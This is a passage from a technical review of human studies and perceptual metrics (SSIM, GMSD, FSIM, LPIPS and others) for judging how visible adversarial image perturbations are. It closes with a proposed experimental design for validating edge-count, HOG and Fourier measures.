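Khormali and colleagues attribute the low GTSRB score to participants' unfamiliarity with road signs. Sixteen of the 70 did not finish that part, and some complained about the 43 possible labels. The explanation is plausible, but they report no scores for unaltered signs, so the effect of the perturbation is unknown. The earlier JSMA study included unaltered digits for comparison.

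This experiment tested whether participants could recognize the objects, not whether they could see the perturbations. The paper's conclusion is unclear about this difference. It states that participants could "easily detect" the adversarial examples, but "detect" here means naming the objects.

### Two large studies of visibility

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they noticed the changes. They tested 20 attacks in 23 settings on six image sets. Ten were attacks on ordinary classifiers, with a default limit of eight grey steps. The rest were backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the classifier so that it responds to a hidden trigger, such as a small black-and-white square in the corner of a picture.

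Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 20 items each. The questionnaire had three versions, and the table gives the share of altered and clean items that students flagged in each.

| Task | Altered items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a picture with its original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Judge one picture after seeing three clean examples from the same set | 62.2% | 12.5% |
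| Judge one picture without examples | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Inspectors without examples were slightly worse at telling altered pictures from clean ones than inspectors with examples. The difference between the percentages of altered and clean pictures they flagged was 44.2 points, compared with 49.7 for inspectors with examples. Liu and colleagues concluded that inspectors without examples are not the weakest because they flagged more of the altered pictures, but those inspectors also flagged nearly twice as many clean ones.

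Detection rates differed greatly between attacks. In the side-by-side task, participants detected C&W in 23.3% of pairs and attacks that added a small patch in 92.7% on average. They detected a photo filter that recoloured the whole picture in 98.6% of pairs, but flagged it in only 33% to 39% of pictures shown alone.

Noise was harder to detect in ImageNet photographs, which are full of detail, than in synthetic digits on clean backgrounds. This fits masking, although display size could also explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small pictures fourfold and shrank the ImageNet ones slightly, which also made the noise on the digits coarser.

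Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected ratings under controlled conditions for *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They altered 400 photographs of 512 × 512 pixels with 12 attacks at various strengths and kept the 10,586 pictures that fooled the classifier. Sixty observers aged 22 to 30 took part, with 15 rating each picture. The observers used identical monitors in fixed lighting and sat about four picture heights away, which gives about 36 pixels per degree of visual angle.

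Earlier rating studies had used a standard five-grade scale that runs from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". It gives every invisible perturbation the same grade, so the researchers replaced it with a two-step procedure:

1. The observer compares the original and the altered copy for five seconds and decides whether the difference is easy to see.
2. If it is easy to see, the observer rates how annoying it is, from 0 to just under 80. If it is not, the observer looks at a greyscale map of the differences, first multiplied by 5 and then by up to 20. The score runs from 80, for a difference that appears at 5 times, to 100, for one that doesn't appear even at 20 times.

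At the top of this scale, observers look at an amplified map, so they judge the size of the pixel changes rather than their visibility in the picture. Norms also measure that size, so some agreement between norms and these ratings is built in.

The researchers also handled outliers unusually, dropping any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean. With 15 raters, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation to each side, so if ratings follow a bell curve, the rule discards about 60% of them. The averages may not change much, because the rule trims both ends, but they are based on far fewer than 15 ratings per picture.

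### Which measures agree with observers

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* compared fifteen measures with human ratings in 2019, and *Visual Quality Assessment of Adversarially Attacked Images* describes STAAQ, another database of ratings, for testing popular measures. Neither study scored edge counts, HOG distance or the 2017 version of high-frequency energy. No published study appears to have compared any of these three, as Jang and colleagues defined them, with human judgements of adversarial pictures.

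The nearest relatives that researchers have tested are two measures based on image gradients. Gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD) computes the size of the gradient at each pixel in the original (m₁) and in the altered copy (m₂), and compares them with

s = (2m₁m₂ + c) / (m₁² + m₂² + c).

The similarity s is 1 where the gradients are equal in size, and GMSD is the standard deviation of s over the picture. The constant c, usually 170 for brightness from 0 to 255, keeps faint changes in flat areas from counting as large ones. A larger constant e could do the same for HOG. If a gradient rises from 0 to 8 in a flat area, s falls to 0.73. The same increase from 40 to 48 in a textured area lowers s only to 0.98, so GMSD allows for masking.

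The feature similarity index (FSIM) multiplies the same comparison of gradients by a similar comparison of phase congruency, which is high where the waves that make up a picture align, as they do at edges and corners. It then averages the result, giving more weight to places with high phase congruency. Unlike HOG, neither GMSD nor the greyscale version of FSIM records the direction of the gradients.

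*Hide and Seek* correlated each measure's average value for an attack with how often people detected that attack. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation. The table omits the signs because some measures rise with similarity and others with difference.

| Measure | Side by side, all attacks | Single picture with examples, all attacks | Single picture with examples, noise attacks only |
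|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| FSIM | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Focal frequency loss | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Fourier L1 distance | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

FSIM ranks noise attacks well but fails when the comparison includes other kinds of attack. The attack with a small square in the corner scores 0.96 and C&W scores 0.92, which would make the square the fainter change. Participants, however, found patches easy to see and C&W hard to see. A small patch changes few pixels, so averaging over the whole picture dilutes its effect on the score. HOG distance probably shares this weakness, as JSMA's low HOG distances on the traffic signs suggest.

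The last two rows are the closest evidence about the Fourier measure. Focal frequency loss multiplies squared differences between Fourier coefficients by weights that favour the largest differences. It closely followed the mean squared pixel change, staying at 59% to 60% of it for FGSM, PGD and four similar attacks. Its correlations are therefore close to those of the L2 norm, as Parseval's theorem would suggest.

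The Fourier L1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them, so Parseval's theorem does not tie it to the L2 norm. It did slightly better than the L2 norm on noise attacks, but with only 12 such attacks, a difference of 0.06 does not mean much. It also counts low frequencies, which the 2017 measure discards.

*Stealthiness Assessment* worked with individual pictures. Its table includes Pearson correlations, which are high only if the points lie close to a straight line.

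| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| L2 norm | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| FSIM | 0.735 | 0.825 |
| GMSD | 0.790 | 0.889 |
| A2SM, a neural network trained on these ratings | 0.984 | 0.978 |

The peak signal-to-noise ratio ranks pictures of the same size exactly as the L2 norm does, so the two have the same Spearman correlation. GMSD's correlation was better than the L2 norm's by only 0.004. Comparing gradients therefore added almost nothing on this set, even though GMSD includes a form of masking.

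The figures may overstate how well measures that grow with the strength of the perturbation match human sight. FGSM pictures in the set had limits from about 1 to 20 grey steps, and a change of 20 steps is obviously easier to see than a change of one. Ranking different patterns of similar size is harder. In one example, an FGSM picture had a ratio of 28.35 decibels and an average rating of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture from another attack, which shifts parts of the image slightly, had a much better rating (0.58) despite a worse ratio (27.36 decibels), which means its squared pixel changes were about 26% larger.

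### Measures in current use

Researchers now describe the visibility of perturbations mainly with other full-reference measures:

- **SSIM** compares the two pictures window by window in average brightness, contrast and the arrangement of light and dark.
- **LPIPS** compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures.
- **DISTS** also compares a network's responses, but separates their overall averages, which describe texture, from their position-by-position agreement, which describes structure.
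- **Colour distances** such as CIEDE2000 measure how different the colours of matching pixels look.

SSIM includes masking through its second factor,

(2σ₁₂ + C) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of brightness in the two windows, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and C is about 58.5 for brightness from 0 to 255. Suppose an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of eight grey steps. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2, the factor falls to 0.51. In grass with a standard deviation of 40, it falls only to 0.98.

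DISTS gives a low distance when one patch of grass is replaced by another with similar texture. This is suitable for judging general quality, but a person comparing the two pictures closely could still find the difference.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported nine indices for the same pictures because individual indices can disagree and attackers can optimise against them. Six are full-reference measures, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. Two score the altered picture alone, and the ninth, FID, compares whole sets of pictures. None is an edge count or a HOG distance. The only explicit frequency measure is the low-frequency difference that Luo and colleagues used.

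Dai and colleagues cite Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), among others, for the point that a small norm does not guarantee that two pictures look alike. They also draw on *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a 2025 survey and benchmark by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues that compared 23 attacks designed to fool classifiers the attacker cannot inspect. With changes limited to 16 grey steps, almost all of the attacks scored worse than plain PGD on a range of perceptual measures.

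Reporting nine indices protects against the weaknesses of any single one, but the indices are still not independent of the attack. Dai and colleagues tuned the main setting of their method separately for each base attack to get the best scores on these indices, using the same 1,000 pictures as in the evaluation. Some of the reported improvement may come from that tuning.

*Stealthiness Assessment* found that A2SM, the measure that agreed best with the study's observers, is also vulnerable to attack. An attack that changed pixels in already altered pictures by about one grey step raised A2SM's predicted ratings by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, although the pictures looked much the same as before. The paper recommends A2SM only for judging finished perturbations, not for guiding an attack.

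### A study that would validate the three measures

To validate these measures, a study would have to show that each one predicts what people see better than the L2 norm alone does. The design below is one way to test this.

The researchers choose photographs that contain both a smooth area and a textured one. They make ten kinds of perturbation. Four come from FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and NewtonFool, and six are constructed: a one-pixel chessboard, a smooth wave, random noise, scattered dots, a moved outline and a colour change at equal brightness. They scale each kind to the same five L2 norms and place it in either the smooth area or the textured one, which gives 100 conditions. Some scaled perturbations will no longer fool a classifier, but that does not affect whether people can see them.

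In each trial, the observer sees the original picture above two others, one identical to it and one altered. The observer has to pick the altered one, so guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

Fifty observers do 400 trials each. Half view the screen at 36 pixels per degree, as in *Stealthiness Assessment*, and half sit twice as far away. Each condition gets 100 answers at each distance, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Doubling the distance moves the cutoff of the 2017 Fourier measure from 9 to 18 cycles per degree but doesn't change the measure's score for a given picture. If detection falls sharply at the greater distance for some patterns but not for others, the measure can't predict visibility correctly at both distances.

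Jang and colleagues suggested recruiting people on Mechanical Turk to judge how visible perturbations are. Liu and colleagues tried this in *Hide and Seek* with 200 questionnaires, but workers called about half of the pairs different whether the pictures were identical or completely unlike each other. Running the study in a laboratory avoids this problem and fixes the viewing distance, though catch trials with obvious differences would still be useful.

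The edge count and HOG distance both have several adjustable settings. If researchers try enough combinations, one is likely to match the viewers' answers by chance, so they should choose the settings on half of the photographs and test them on the other half.

**Analysis.** Let p be the share of correct answers in a condition. On the first half of the photographs, the researchers fit

log[(p − 0.5)/(1 − p)] = a + b log‖δ‖₂ + c·m,

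where m is the measure and a, b and c are constants. They fit it again without m, and compare how well the two versions predict the answers on the other half. Because every kind of perturbation has the same five norms, the version without m cannot explain why people see one pattern more easily than another. To find out how good a prediction could be, the researchers also check how well one half of the observers predicts the other half.

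The same data would also show how often each measure misses a visible perturbation. If observers reliably detect the perturbation in 60 of the 100 conditions and the edge count stays the same in 45 of those, the edge count's miss rate is 75%.
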